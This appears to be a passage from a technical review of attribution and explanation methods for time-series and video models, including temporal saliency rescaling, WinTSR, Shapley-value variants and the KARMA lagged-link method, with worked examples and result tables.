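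The probe helps explain why. It is a simple classifier that predicts a frame's place in the clip from the average activation of the frame's tokens at a given layer. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the probe's accuracy was 16% at the input to the language model, 27% three layers later, 47% after eight layers and 84% after twenty. With reversed position indices, it was only 18% after twenty layers. Rahman concludes that the middle layers use the position code to build a representation of frame order, and that they don't build one when the code is wrong.

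The first half of this conclusion has good support. The claim that the representation is never built is harder to establish. Rahman trained the probe on normal clips, so it can find order information only in the form the model uses for those clips. His other results show that this form can change. On clips with shuffled frames and corrected indices, the same probe identified a frame's original place 14% of the time. A probe trained on those altered clips reached 51%, although at a different layer.

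It is also unclear how closely a frame's position in the input relates to the order of events. When Rahman shuffled the frames and numbered them in their new order, the probe still identified a frame's new position 80% of the time, but its original position only about 1% of the time. The information the probe reads from the middle layers is therefore closer to an input position than to a record of what happened. A model could encode that a frame is the fifth of ten without encoding that the cup in it has already fallen, and a linear probe cannot show whether the model uses the position when it answers.

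## Scores that blur time steps with variables

An explanation has to locate two events before it can show whether a model uses their order. In a multivariate series, an event happens in particular variables at particular time steps, and an attribution map can highlight the right steps but the wrong variables. For example, a map for an intensive-care patient might correctly mark hour 30 but give a high score to every reading from that hour, even though only the blood pressure had changed. The 2020 benchmark by Ismail and colleagues showed that standard attribution methods often fail in this way.

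### Planted signals

The benchmark has 70 artificial data sets, each made of series with 50 variables and 50 time steps. Ismail and colleagues combined ten layouts of a planted signal with seven kinds of random background, including plain noise, noisy waves and autoregressive series, in which each value depends on earlier ones. The layouts fall into five groups:

- Middle Box: the signal fills a fixed block of cells.
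- Moving Box: the block is in a different place in each series.
- Rare Time: most variables carry the signal, but only for a few time steps.
- Rare Feature: a few variables carry the signal for most of the time steps.
- Positional: the class depends on which steps or which variables carry the signal, not on its value.

In the first four groups, the signal is a constant, usually 1, added to the planted cells in one class and subtracted from them in the other. The planted cells cover more than 35% of the table when the boxes are normal-sized, less than 10% when they are small, and less than 5% in the Rare layouts.

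Ismail and colleagues trained LSTMs, temporal convolutional networks and transformers on these data, and reported results for models with accuracy above 95%. They applied ten attribution methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and several ways of estimating Shapley values, and used randomly assigned scores as a control.

Their evaluation selects the highest-scored cells that together hold a chosen percentage of the map's total score, replaces them with fresh background noise, and measures the drop in the model's accuracy. Because the experimenters generated the background themselves, the altered series still resemble the training data, which is rarely the case when a deletion test uses real recordings.

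A drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the selected cells are the planted ones, so the benchmark also measures precision and recall, weighted by score. If $R_c$ is the score of cell $c$, $S$ is the set of selected cells and $P$ is the set of planted cells,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{c\in S\cap P}R_c}{\sum_{c\in S}R_c}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{c\in S\cap P}R_c}{\sum_{c\in P}R_c}$$

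Suppose a map selects three cells with scores of 6, 3 and 1, and only the first is planted. The map's weighted precision is 6/10, although only one of the three cells is correct. The benchmark repeats the calculation for different percentages and reports the areas under the precision curve, the recall curve and the precision-recall curve (AUPR).

### The right step, the wrong variable

The methods were much better at finding time steps than variables. When Ismail and colleagues scored the maps on variables alone, recall was very high and precision very low, because a map that marked one cell in a time step tended to mark nearly all the others in that step. In the Rare Time examples, the maps marked the correct steps but did not separate the variables with the signal from those without it.

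The choice of network affected map quality more than the choice of attribution method, and in many cases the maps were little better than random scores. A steep drop in accuracy did not guarantee a good map, since the methods that produced the steepest drops mostly had the lowest precision and recall.

To look for the cause, Ismail and colleagues gave the same data to a convolutional network for images, which treats the table of variables and time steps as a picture. Its maps highlighted the planted cells, while those from the temporal convolutional network spread across the variables at each informative time step. They also reshaped images of handwritten digits into series with different numbers of variables. A 28-by-28 image became a series of 28 variables over 28 steps, two variables over 392 steps, or one variable over 784 steps. The maps were clear for the single-variable version and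 harder to read for the other two.

Ismail and colleagues concluded that attribution fails when a model's input mixes the time and variable dimensions, but left the mathematical mechanism an open question. The single-variable result is partly true by construction, because when a time step has only one variable, there is no other variable to confuse it with.

The image comparison is more informative, and the structures of the two networks suggest a possible reason for the difference. In a typical temporal convolutional network, each filter in the first layer combines all the variables at a time step, so their gradients pass through the same units. If the later layers depend strongly on these units, every variable in the step can get a large gradient. An image network's filters cover only a small patch of variables, which keeps the gradients more local. Another possible reason is that the two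 networks learned to use different cells. If a model responds to noise in a cell that has no signal, a map that marks the cell may describe the model correctly even though it is wrong about the data.

*Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series* (Ismail, 2022) describes an additional problem with recurrent networks. In an LSTM, the gradient weakens as it travels back from the output to early time steps. An LSTM carries information forward in a memory, and at each step a "forget gate" multiplies the old contents by a number between 0 and 1. The gradient passes back through the same gates, so with a gate value of 0.9 at every step, only about 1.5% of the gradient would remain after 40 steps.

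The effect also appeared when Ismail trained an LSTM to identify which task a person was performing from scans of activity in different brain regions over time. The map assigned far more importance to step 40 than to the earlier steps. A modified LSTM, which could attend directly to inputs from earlier steps, showed no such bias.

### How much the artificial data can show

When Ismail and colleagues submitted the benchmark to NeurIPS, one reviewer objected that most of its data sets were really images with one axis relabelled as time. The published version has autoregressive and other time-dependent backgrounds, but the planted signals are still mostly blocks of cells with a constant added.

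Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, showed that a model can recognise such a block without using the order of the time steps. They used the benchmark's method to generate three data sets with 20 variables and 100 steps, and planted the signal in ten variables for ten steps. A ridge classifier, a linear model that gives each cell a fixed weight, classified all three perfectly, while two specialised time-series classifiers scored between 82% and 100%. The ridge classifier has no information about which steps are neighbours, so shuffling the steps in the same way for every series would not change its accuracy. Its weights also identified the planted cells almost perfectly.

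Serramazza and colleagues recommend against using these data sets to study time-series classification or its explanations. Their own versions had only 100 training series and a block that never moved, which suits a linear model. But even when the block moves, a model doesn't need the order of the time steps. In the normal-sized Moving Box with plain noise, the signal raises or lowers the sum of all 2,500 cells by at least 875, while the noise typically shifts it by about 50, so a model could classify these series from the sum alone.

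The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can locate important cells, but it mostly cannot test whether the method recovers order, spacing or rates of change. The blurring is still a serious problem, since a method that can't locate a constant block is unlikely to do better with a subtler signal. In *XTSC-Bench*, Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023) built a tool for testing explanations of time-series classifiers and found that the methods still needed to become more robust and reliable, especially for multivariate series. The benchmark's data sets are still in use, and six of the synthetic ones are included in this tool, according to *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026).

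### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since the maps found time steps more reliably than variables, Ismail and colleagues proposed to score the two separately and multiply the results. Their method, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), works on top of any existing attribution method:

1. Compute the attribution map $R(X)$ for the original series.
2. Set all variables at time step $t$ to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over the whole map. The total is the time score of step $t$. Repeat for every step.
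3. For each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, mask one variable at a time and add up the changes in the map in the same way to get the variable scores.
4. Multiply each variable score by the time score to get the final score of the cell.

The time score is

$$\Delta_t^{\text{time}} = \sum_{i,s}\big|R_{i,s}(X)-R_{i,s}(X_{\text{without step }t})\big|$$

where the sum covers every variable $i$ and every time step $s$.

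For example, suppose that over three time steps variable A is 2, 3, 1 and variable B is 4, 1, 2. The model uses only step 2 and outputs $(A_2+B_2)^2$, which is 16. The gradient with respect to each of $A_2$ and $B_2$ is $2(A_2+B_2)=8$, so the gradient map gives them equal scores, although $A_2$ is three times as large as $B_2$.

Masking step 2 reduces both gradients from 8 to 0, so its time score is 16. Masking the other steps changes nothing. Within step 2, masking A leaves a sum of 1 and reduces both gradients to 2, so A's variable score is 12. Masking B leaves a sum of 3 and reduces both gradients to 6, so B's variable score is 4. The final scores are 16 × 12 = 192 for A and 16 × 4 = 64 for B. The rescaled map gives A three times the score of B and zero to every cell the model ignores.

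The method works only if removing part of the input changes the map. If a model only adds up weighted readings, its gradients are the same for every input, so rescaling them gives a score of zero everywhere.

For the temporal convolutional network, TSR improved the gradient maps on both box layouts:

| Method | Middle Box: AUPR | Middle Box: area under precision | Moving Box: AUPR | Moving Box: area under precision |
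|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.328 | 0.225 | 0.229 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.300 | 0.241 | 0.247 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with TSR | 0.399 | 0.381 | 0.335 | 0.326 |

TSR improved on the plain gradient by 0.068 on Middle Box and 0.110 on Moving Box. It beat Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values and the best of the other methods in the table, by only about 0.05 on each. TSR did not help SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, probably because noise also changes the map from one calculation to the next.

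These gains take a lot of computing. A full run on a series of 50 variables and 50 steps needs about 50 + 50 × 50 = 2,550 attribution maps instead of one. If each map comes from integrated gradients with 50 gradient calculations, explaining one prediction takes 127,500 calculations. A threshold that excludes 90% of the steps cuts the number of maps to about 300, but another NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper gave no guidance on choosing one. The version that needs the least computing masks each whole time step once and each whole variable once, which takes only 100 maps.

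### What a product of two scores cannot represent

The cheapest version can put high scores on cells that the model ignores. Suppose a model outputs $A_1^2+B_3^2$, so that variable A matters only at step 1 and variable B only at step 3, and both of these readings are 3. Masking step 1, step 3, variable A or variable B changes the gradient map by 6 each time, so all four get the same score, and the products come out as follows:

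| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: gradient | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A: time score × variable score | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| B: gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B: time score × variable score | 36 | 0 | 36 |

The original gradient map was correct, and rescaling it added two false cells. No choice of scores could avoid this. A needs a nonzero score because it matters at step 1, and step 3 needs one because B matters there, so the product of the two, which is the score for A at step 3, can't be zero. A doctor reading such a map couldn't tell that an early fever and a late drop in blood pressure were the two relevant events.

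Full TSR may avoid the false cells, depending on how step 3 of the procedure works. Ismail and colleagues describe it as masking a variable at one time step, but in their notation the variable is set to zero throughout the series. The stated amount of computation fits single-cell masking, since masking whole variables would take only 50 extra maps. With single-cell masking, A at step 3 correctly gets zero, but the time score still distorts comparisons between steps. If a third variable also has a reading of 3 at step 3 and the model adds its square to the output, the time score of that step doubles. B's final score then rises from 36 to 72 while A's stays at 36, although the model treats the two readings the same way.

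Other researchers changed the network instead. *XCM* (2020) describes a classifier with two branches. Filters in the first branch process each variable separately, while filters in the second slide along the time axis. Grad-CAM then uses the first branch to produce a map for the variables and the second to produce a map for the time steps.

dCAM feeds the network many rearrangements of the variables and tracks how the score at each time step changes as a variable changes position. Serramazza and colleagues tested it on recordings of people lifting a weight overhead. It ranked the hips as the most important of eight body points, although classifiers given only one point did worst with the hips and best with the elbows. They also applied SHAP to a different classifier, and it ranked the hips last. The two classifiers may have relied on different points, so the difference in rankings may not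 be entirely due to dCAM.

### WinTSR and recent forecasters

*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) adapts TSR to forecasting and greatly reduces the computation it needs. A forecasting model typically takes a fixed window of past values, such as the last 96 hours, and predicts the next 24. Windowed temporal saliency rescaling (WinTSR) gives every cell in the window a separate score for each hour of the forecast, so a reading can matter for the next hour but not for the same time tomorrow.

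WinTSR measures changes in the model's output rather than in an attribution map. It first replaces all the variables at each step in the window, one step at a time, with random values and records how much the forecast changes. It normalises these changes to get the time scores. It then replaces one cell at a time and multiplies the resulting change in the forecast by the time score for that cell's step. For a window of 96 hours with five variables, this takes 96 + 480 = 576 model runs and no gradients. On hourly electricity data, explaining the forecasts of iTransformer, a recent transformer, took 6.3 minutes with WinTSR and 1,004 minutes with TSR based on integrated gradients.

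Islam and Fox compared WinTSR with ten other methods on electricity use, road traffic and deaths in intensive care. They explained five models, including iTransformer and CALF, a foundation model that adapts a pretrained language model to time series. To test a map, they replaced its top-scored 5–15% of cells with random values and measured the effect on the output, called comprehensiveness. They also measured sufficiency, the effect of replacing all the other cells instead. A good map should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The table gives both for iTransformer, with comprehensiveness first.

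| Method | Electricity | Traffic | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinTSR | 12.7 / 14.5 | 10.8 / 21.3 | 0.48 / 0.47 |
| Feature ablation | 10.7 / 16.3 | 9.3 / 22.8 | 0.46 / 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.1 / 24.8 | 13.4 / 24.8 | 0.42 / 0.51 |
| TSR | 7.7 / 16.4 | 9.6 / 22.6 | 0.83 / 0.91 |

Across all five models, WinTSR had the best average rank on every data set, with 1.4 for electricity, 1.4 for traffic and 2.4 for intensive care. Feature ablation came second on all three. Like WinTSR, it replaces one cell at a time, but it has no time score, so the gap between the two is a fair estimate of what the rescaling adds. For iTransformer, that gap is modest for electricity and traffic and very small for intensive care.

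Integrated gradients did better than WinTSR on comprehensiveness in several of the forecasting tests, and later evidence suggests that evaluations in this field had underrated integrated gradients. TSR had by far the highest comprehensiveness on the intensive-care data but also the worst sufficiency. Islam and Fox did not run TSR on CALF because it would have taken too long.

These experiments provide little evidence on whether WinTSR separates variables correctly. None of the data sets has a planted signal to compare the maps with. In the electricity and traffic data, four of the five inputs are calendar codes for the month, day, hour and day of the week, which leaves only one measured variable. The test may also favour WinTSR, because the method selects cells where random values disturb the output and the evaluation then puts random values into those cells. Both steps can produce out-of-distribution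 inputs, such as an hour code that jumps to an impossible value and back.

The time score can also hide a relation between variables. Suppose a model outputs the difference between two readings from the same hour, and both readings are 2. Replacing either one with zero changes the output by 2, but replacing both leaves it at zero. The time score is then zero, and so are the final scores of both readings. WinTSR's random replacements make an exact zero unlikely, but the time score would still understate how much the model depends on each reading.

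For electricity and traffic, the maps from most methods peaked at the latest hour and at the same hour a day earlier, which is plausible for data with a daily rhythm. As with the two ends of the QT interval, the peaks don't show how the model combines the readings.

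## Direct and indirect influence between time steps

An attribution map can peak at a time step whose value the model does not use. Time series are usually autocorrelated, so an early value helps to predict later ones, and some attribution methods credit it for a later value that the model does use. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's temperature by copying today's. It does not use yesterday's temperature, but someone who knew only that yesterday was hot would expect a high forecast, because hot days tend to follow hot days. Yesterday's influence on the forecast is indirect, or mediated, because it passes through today's temperature.

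The score for yesterday's reading depends on the method. Methods such as WinTSR, which change yesterday's reading, keep today's and rerun the model, give yesterday's reading a score of zero. Methods that compare the average forecast after hot days with the overall average give it a positive score.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, a preprint from July 2026, shows how the second calculation can mislead. Let $x_1$ be yesterday's value, $x_2$ today's value and $\varepsilon$ random noise, with

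$$x_2 = \delta x_1 + \varepsilon$$

If a model outputs $\beta x_2$, learning $x_1$ shifts the expected output by $\beta\delta(x_1-\mu_1)$, where $\mu_1$ is the average of $x_1$ and $\delta$ is the expected change in $x_2$ per unit change in $x_1$. With $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, learning that yesterday was two degrees hotter than average raises the expected forecast by one degree. If the model instead outputs $x_2 - x_1$, the same information lowers the expected forecast by one degree. A score that records only the size of the shift is the same for both models, even though only the second uses yesterday's temperature directly.

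### The model dependency graph

The preprint proposes judging explanations against a graph of what the model has learned. The graph has a node for each input cell and each forecast value. An arrow runs from an input to a forecast if the input carries information about the forecast that the other inputs and forecasts do not. Formally, the arrow is present unless the two are conditionally independent given all the other inputs and forecasts. Because every arrow runs from an input to a forecast, the graph has no loops and is therefore a directed acyclic graph (DAG).

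An attribution map becomes a graph of the same kind if the user averages the scores over many series and draws an arrow wherever the average exceeds a threshold. The explanation is "DAG-faithful" if its graph and the model's graph imply the same conditional independencies. The preprint derives two conditions for the scores:

- Realistic data only: two models that give the same outputs on every input that can occur must get the same scores.
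- Conditional separation: an input must get zero if it adds no information about the output once the other inputs are known.

Read literally, the definition can miss an input's influence when a model has several outputs. Suppose a model copies one reading into two forecasts. The second forecast equals the reading, so once it is known, the reading adds no information about the first forecast, and the arrow from the reading to the first forecast disappears. The arrow to the second forecast disappears for the same reason, even though the reading fully determines both forecasts. The tests in the preprint have only one forecast, so this problem does not affect them.

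### Three two-step models

The tests use one variable, two time steps and three models:

$$f_1 = \beta x_2,\qquad f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1,\qquad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1)$$

The data for $f_1$ and $f_2$ follow the noisy rule above. Once $x_2$ is known, $x_1$ adds no information about the output of $f_1$, so the correct score for $x_1$ is zero. Under $f_2$, the score for $x_1$ should be above zero.

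For $f_3$, the preprint removes the noise, so that $x_2$ always equals $\delta x_1$. The extra term in $f_3$ is zero whenever the two readings follow this rule, so $f_3$ always gives the same outputs as $f_1$. The realistic-data condition therefore requires the same score as for $f_1$, which the preprint takes to be zero.

The preprint applies eight common methods to the three models. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, and TimeSHAP and ShapTime adapt Shapley values to sequences. TS-MULE masks segments of a series and fits a simple model to the results. The other four use gradients. The table gives each method's average score for $x_1$.

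| Method | $f_1$ (should be 0) | $f_2$ (should be above 0) | $f_3$ (should be 0, per the preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

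KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and all four gradient methods get $f_1$ and $f_2$ right and fail only on $f_3$. So six of the eight methods do not confuse direct with mediated influence in the test designed to expose that mistake. This result contradicts part of the preprint's theory, which includes a proof sketch that SHAP must credit $x_1$ under $f_1$ however it fills in missing inputs.

ShapTime clearly fails on $f_1$. TS-MULE fails because of a score of 0.01, which could easily be estimation error in a method that fits a model to perturbed samples. The preprint also tests FIT, WinIT and Dynamask, which it describes as the closest to its conditions, and there Dynamask's score of 0.01 counts as detecting the real link in $f_2$. Both results use a threshold of exactly zero, and a threshold of 0.05 would reverse TS-MULE's failure and Dynamask's detection.

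### When one input fixes the other

The argument against the other six methods depends on $f_3$, but the definition of the graph doesn't support it. In the noise-free data, $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine each other, so neither adds information given the other, and the definition removes both of their arrows. The preprint's diagram of this case keeps the arrow from $x_2$, but the definition gives a graph with no arrows, even though the forecast depends entirely on the inputs.

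The realistic-data condition leads to the same difficulty. On these data, a model that outputs $\beta\delta x_1$ and never reads $x_2$ gives the same forecasts as $f_1$. The condition then requires both models to receive the same scores, so no method that meets it can report that $f_1$ reads today's value and the other reads yesterday's.

Real sensor readings almost always contain some noise, and noise reverses the conclusion about $f_3$. If $x_2 = \delta x_1 + \varepsilon$, the extra term equals $\gamma\varepsilon$ instead of zero, so $f_3$ no longer matches $f_1$. The output of $f_3$ now changes with $x_1$ even when $x_2$ is known, so $x_1$ gets an arrow under the definition, however small the noise. The nonzero scores in the last column would then be correct.

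The example still raises a reasonable concern, because neighbouring readings from a fast sensor may be nearly identical, and a gradient then measures the effect of changing one without the other, which rarely happens. A user might want to know how often such a change occurs as well as how strongly the model would react. But this is a matter of degree, and a graph in which each arrow is either present or absent can't show it.

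### True to the model or true to the data

Whether $x_1$ deserves credit under $f_3$ is a version of an older dispute about Shapley values, over how to fill in the inputs that are missing from a subset $S$. Two common choices are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big],\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The conditional version fills in missing values that are likely given the known ones. If yesterday was hot, it mostly uses hot values for today. The interventional version draws the missing values from the data, ignoring the known ones, so it may combine a hot yesterday with a freezing today.

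Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but used the interventional one as an approximation because it is easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the interventional version is itself the right quantity. In their example, a model outputs $x_1$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Conditional Shapley values assign 0.25 to each input, although the model never uses $x_2$. Interventional values assign 0.5 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

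Janzing and colleagues reason that an explanation concerns the causes of a program's output. The inputs cause the output, however they are related outside the program, and an experimenter can set each input separately. However, the program may then run on combinations of inputs that never occur. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional values for risk management for this reason. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both choices have serious problems, since conditional values require a further model of how the inputs depend on one another.

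Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked features, in turn, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the interventional method ranked the features. This test favours that method because it changes one input at a time without changing related ones, but it is still relevant to an applicant who wants to know which entries on the form affected the decision.

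In another experiment, they simulated patients' responses to a drug from 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional values identified more of the 40 genes because they split credit between the genes the model used and correlated genes it left out. A biologist looking for causes of the response would want to find those omitted genes, even though the model doesn't use them.

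For linear models, Chen and colleagues give the interventional Shapley value as the input's coefficient times the input's difference from its mean, $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$. The coefficient of $x_1$ is zero in $f_1$, $\gamma$ in $f_2$ and $-\gamma\delta$ in $f_3$. The gradient scores in the earlier table are the absolute values of these coefficients, with $|\gamma|=|\delta|=0.5$. So the scores from methods that "fail" on $f_3$ correctly reflect that its formula contains $x_1$.

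The next table shows one case, with $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = \delta = 0.5$, averages of zero, and readings $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$. For the noisy data, $x_1$ and the noise both have a variance of 1. The last column is the output minus its expected value given only the other input. This simple score meets both of the preprint's conditions.

| Input and model | Interventional Shapley | Conditional Shapley | Given the other input |
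|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ under $f_1$, noisy data | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $x_1$ under $f_2$, noisy data | 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| $x_1$ under $f_3$, exact data | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $x_2$ under $f_3$, exact data | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last column has the preprint's preferred answer for $x_1$ in every row, but it also gives zero to $x_2$ under $f_3$, so no input gets credit for the output of 1. Interventional Shapley values describe the formula, while conditional Shapley values split that output evenly because both readings fit the data.

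The interventional answer is the useful one for someone who maintains the model. If a sensor fault sets yesterday's reading to zero, $f_1$ still outputs 1, but $f_3$ outputs 1.5. An explanation based only on past data would not distinguish the two models until the fault occurred.

The extra term in $f_3$ is also a simple anomaly detector, because it responds only when the usual relation between two readings breaks down. In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) explain such detectors by replacing one sensor's readings with readings from normal periods in which the other sensors behaved similarly. They prove that the resulting score differs from the interventional score by at most $L \times W$, where $L$ limits how strongly the detector can respond to that sensor and $W$ is the distance between the sensor's usual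 distribution and its distribution given the other sensors. The choice of score therefore matters little for a nearly independent sensor but can matter a great deal for one closely linked to the others. Mishra and colleagues call the difference a bias of the interventional score, which assumes the true-to-the-data view.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes causal Shapley values, which divide an input's effect into direct and indirect parts but require a causal graph of the inputs. For the model that copies today's temperature, yesterday's temperature would have no direct effect, but it would have a positive indirect effect if it influences today's. If a slow-moving pressure system caused both temperatures instead, changing yesterday's would not change today's, and the indirect effect would be zero. The order of the readings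 rules out today's temperature influencing yesterday's, but it doesn't establish which of these two causal graphs is correct.

### Graphs of lagged links

The preprint also proposes a new format for explanations, a "transition tensor" with one number for each combination of source variable, target variable and lag. With ten variables and 96 time steps, there are 9,600 numbers for each forecast step. The tensor can record that blood pressure three hours ago affects the forecast for heart rate, whereas an ordinary map gives that blood pressure reading one score for the whole forecast. But the preprint gives no general way to calculate numbers that meet its conditions, and lists this as the main open problem.

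*Chain-of-Influence* (Li and Padman, 2025) builds links between time steps into the model itself. Its network for patient records scores the influence of one reading on a later one. The score is the product of the earlier reading's contribution, the later reading's contribution, and the average attention weight between their time steps. The network predicts deaths in intensive care well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.950. But the attention weight is the same for every pair of variables at those two steps. If two readings at hour 10 and two at hour 12 all have large contributions, the formula links every early reading to every late one. As with the products in temporal saliency rescaling, a large score doesn't show that one variable affected the other.

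### KARMA

In *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations*, Tunyi (2026) proposes KARMA, a method for extracting lagged links from a trained forecaster. KARMA replaces the forecaster with a large table of probabilities and reads the links from the table. Tunyi's code and the preprint's code are on the same GitHub account, so the two papers probably share an author, and KARMA should not count as independent support for the preprint's argument.

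KARMA first determines how much history the forecaster needs. It keeps the last $K$ time steps of each input window, replaces everything earlier with a baseline and measures the average change in the forecast. It tries several baselines and increases $K$ until the average change for at least one of them is below a chosen tolerance. In Tunyi's example, a temporal convolutional network predicted air pollution and weather in Beijing from 24 time steps of 11 variables. With $K = 4$, the average change was 0.046, just under the tolerance of 0.049.

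The test supports a weaker claim than Tunyi's description of the forecaster as "provably insensitive" to anything older than $K$ steps. It measures an average, so older values could matter a great deal in a few unusual windows. It also uses the baseline that disturbs the forecast least, and another baseline might disturb it more.

Next, KARMA sorts the values of each variable into two to five bins with roughly equal numbers of readings, such as "low", "medium" and "high". The last $K$ steps form a history $h$, a short sequence of bins. For each history in the training data, KARMA samples real windows that match it, runs the forecaster on them and counts how often the forecast falls into each bin. These counts give a Markov transition kernel, $T(s\mid h)$, the probability that the forecast falls into bin $s$ after history $h$. The kernel describes the forecaster's behaviour, not what happened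 next in the data.

To measure the link from one variable at one lag, KARMA replaces that entry of the history with each of the $N$ possible bins in turn and averages the resulting probabilities. The strength of the link is the average distance between the original probabilities and this mixture:

$$\rho=\sum_h \pi(h)\,\frac12\sum_s\Big|\,T(s\mid h)-\frac1N\sum_{b=1}^{N}T(s\mid h_{b})\Big|$$

Here $\pi(h)$ is the frequency of history $h$, and $h_b$ is the same history with the chosen entry set to bin $b$. KARMA keeps links above a threshold $\lambda$.

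For example, suppose there are two bins, "cold" and "warm", and two days of history. The forecast is "warm" with probability 0.9 if today is warm and 0.1 if today is cold, regardless of yesterday's bin. The mixture over today's two bins gives 0.5, which is 0.4 away from either value, so today's link has a strength of 0.4. Replacing yesterday's bin does not change the forecast, so its link has a strength of zero. The link strengths therefore separate direct from mediated influence, as the preprint requires.

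The kernel also keeps the order of events. It treats "cold, then warm" and "warm, then cold" as different histories, and a user can compare the forecasts that follow them. The list of links does not keep that order, because each link concerns one variable at one lag.

In the Beijing example, most of the strongest links ran from a variable to its own next value. The strongest link between different variables ran from dew point to temperature, and most influence came from the latest time step. Tunyi interprets the lag of a link as a physical delay, such as the travel time of an infection, which is valid only if the forecaster has learned the real causes. Tunyi also suggests comparing the forecaster's graph with one estimated from the data, which could reveal links the forecaster learned by mistake.

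### What the bins cost

Sorting values into bins can make mediated influence reappear as a direct link. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's temperature as today's minus 2 degrees, and "warm" means at least 10 degrees. The forecast is then "warm" only if today's temperature is at least 12. Among warm days, those that follow another warm day are more likely to reach 12 than those that follow a cold one. The kernel therefore has different probabilities for the two histories, and KARMA finds a link from yesterday's temperature, even though the model doesn't use it. Narrower bins reduce this error but increase the number of histories.

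With $D$ variables there are $N^{DK}$ possible histories, which for the Beijing example is $3^{44}$, or nearly $10^{21}$. KARMA only estimates probabilities for histories that occur in the data, but the formula for $\rho$ also uses the altered histories $h_b$. In a strongly autocorrelated series, many of these never occur, since a hot hour rarely follows a freezing one. In the noise-free data of $f_3$, changing the bin of one reading but not the other gives a history that cannot occur. Tunyi's error analysis, however, assumes that every altered history does occur.

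The error analysis also doesn't cover the Beijing example. It requires the total estimation error for each history to stay below $\lambda/4$, which is about 0.006 for the threshold used there, but replacing the older steps with a baseline already adds 0.046 to the bound on that error. Tunyi notes that the requirement is sufficient but not necessary, and reports that KARMA recovered the correct links in synthetic tests that didn't meet it. Even when the requirement is met, the analysis only guarantees that the chance of including a false link is below one half.

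### Synthetic and forecasting results

The synthetic tests used five vector autoregressions, formulas in which each forecast is a weighted sum of recent values of all the variables. The nonzero weights are the true links. Precision and recall count all links equally. Tunyi also compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the ranking by true weight, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

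| Variables, lags, true links | KARMA precision | KARMA recall | KARMA tau | TimeSHAP tau | WinIT tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 4, 2, 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 4, 3, 7 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 6, 3, 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 8, 4, 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

KARMA made few mistakes, adding three false links in the third system and missing four of the fourteen real ones in the largest. Its rankings were clearly better than TimeSHAP's in the three larger systems, although WinIT nearly matched KARMA in the last.

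These conditions were favourable, however. KARMA received the correct value of $K$, so the tests did not cover its method for choosing one. The methods also explained the exact formulas rather than trained networks. Tunyi left integrated gradients out of the comparison because they recover the weights of a linear formula exactly. A standard gradient method would therefore have done at least as well as KARMA here, with much less computation.

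Tunyi did include integrated gradients in tests on trained forecasters. These covered three types of network and three data sets: electricity transformers, Beijing air pollution and exchange rates. Each test removed the quarter of the time steps that a method ranked highest, filled them with values predicted from the preceding steps and measured the change in the forecast. KARMA scored highest or tied for highest in five of the nine combinations of network and data set. Its clearest win was on the transformer data with a temporal convolutional network, where it scored 0.71 and the next-best methods scored 0.49. On the Beijing data with a GRU, a type of recurrent network, it scored 0.18, compared with 0.29 for integrated gradients. No method scored above 0.06 on exchange rates, which move almost at random.

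The test removed all the variables at a time step together, so it measured only whether KARMA had found the important steps. A graph with the right lags but the wrong variables would have scored just as well.

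## Dividing credit among events, frames and forecast steps

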